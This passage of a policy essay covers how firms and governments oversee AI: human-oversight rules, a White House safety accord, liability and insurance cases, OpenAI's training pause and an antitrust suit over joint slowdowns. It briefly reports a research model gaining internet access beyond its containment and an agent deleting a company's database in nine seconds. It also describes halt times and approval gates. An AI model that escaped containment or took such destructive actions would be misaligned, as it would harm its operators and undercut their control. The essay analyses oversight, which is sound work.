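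Regulators could close this gap without a new law by interpreting the word "effectively" strictly. They could ask firms to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch. If regulators accept a job description and a training certificate instead, many firms will probably keep a person who checks very little.

### The White House accord

The United States has no general law like Article 14. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

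The commitments became more specific on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

So the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. That may only be scheduling, but it means the first commitment they can meet is to have a team and an auditor, neither of which necessarily has the power to stop a release. If the January standards specify what an auditor tests and what a company must do after a bad result, the audits could be as effective as Boeing's audit of grounding jobs.

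The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty of its own for companies that break it. A company that publicly promised audits and then skipped them might face complaints that it had misled customers or investors, but that is a weaker threat than the FAA's cap on Boeing's production.

### Who pays when AI acts alone

Unlike a rule that requires a person, liability leaves the firm to decide how to prevent faults. It raises what a fault costs the firm, which makes more checks worth paying for.

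Courts have rarely accepted the argument that a machine acted on its own. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

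The ruling settled who was responsible, but it gave the airline almost no reason to bring a person back to check the chatbot's answers. If each check cost C$3 and caught every error, checking would pay for itself only if at least one answer in 217 would otherwise lead to a similar award. Most customers who get a bad answer never sue, so bad answers would have to be much more common than that. It would be cheaper to correct the chatbot and pay the occasional claim.

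Larger awards change the calculation, and having a person present doesn't necessarily protect the firm from liability. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, who was using Tesla's Autopilot, was looking for his dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla contested the verdict. A company that relies on people to supervise its software may therefore be held liable when they predictably stop paying attention.

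Some courts are also considering claims against the companies that make AI software. Workday sells software that screens job candidates for employers, and in 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that applicants could sue it for discrimination on the theory that the company acts as the employers' agent. The ruling let the case continue but didn't decide whether the software discriminated. If such claims succeed, software makers will also have a reason to want a person to check rejections.

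In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but don't have to prove that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from an AI wrongly refusing a loan.

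Insurance can weaken all these incentives, because a firm that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. But insurers have been trying to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, were asking US regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

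This kind of exclusion depends on whether AI contributed to the loss, so paying someone to approve the output may not restore the insurance cover. The exclusion also leaves the firm bearing more of its own losses, which makes a good checker more valuable. But a firm too small to pay for a disaster has little reason to check, because if it goes bankrupt, its victims bear the rest of the loss.

A more promising kind of insurance policy ties payouts to measured performance. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer selling such a policy needs to know the system's error rate, and would have good reason to charge less if a human checker demonstrably lowers it, but not if the checker approves everything.

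### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, although none of these rules required it to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the episode, which began when a research model gained limited access to the internet. In August, OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

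The second pause must have set OpenAI back, since it held up the company's most valuable research while competitors kept working, but OpenAI hasn't shown by how much. The pause is good evidence against the claim that competition makes every kind of restraint impossible. But it lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, and OpenAI had its own interest in stopping, because a model that escaped its control could have seriously damaged the company. A developer that will pause briefly after a scare may still refuse to work more slowly for good.

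The changes that followed will probably matter more than the lost days. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live access to the internet, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, along with a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. These approval gates are few and each covers a major decision, so they are far less of a burden than approving every action. The evidence requirement also makes it harder to approve a model with just a signature, although OpenAI still judges its own safety argument.

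OpenAI can now stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast by human standards, but an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes a person or a system to notice a problem and give the order.

### Is it legal to slow down together?

A developer that pauses alone risks losing ground to its rivals. Developers could avoid this by pausing together, but they could then be sued. On 18 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's pause began, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

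The complaint's allegation may be hard to prove. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but executives can favour the same policy without agreeing to anything, and the law strongly protects public calls for government action. The subscribers would need evidence that the companies had committed to one another to slow down. OpenAI's pause doesn't look like such evidence, because it followed an incident at OpenAI and there is no sign that the others paused too.

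The suit could still discourage useful cooperation. If safety staff at two companies wanted to agree on a test that every new model must pass, a lawyer could reasonably worry that this would look like an agreement to delay products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

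In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for safety talks between companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies could use an exemption to protect their profits. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results or accident reports. It would help less with a joint pause, which would restrict output. A government could order a pause itself, and the companies would then not need to agree on one.
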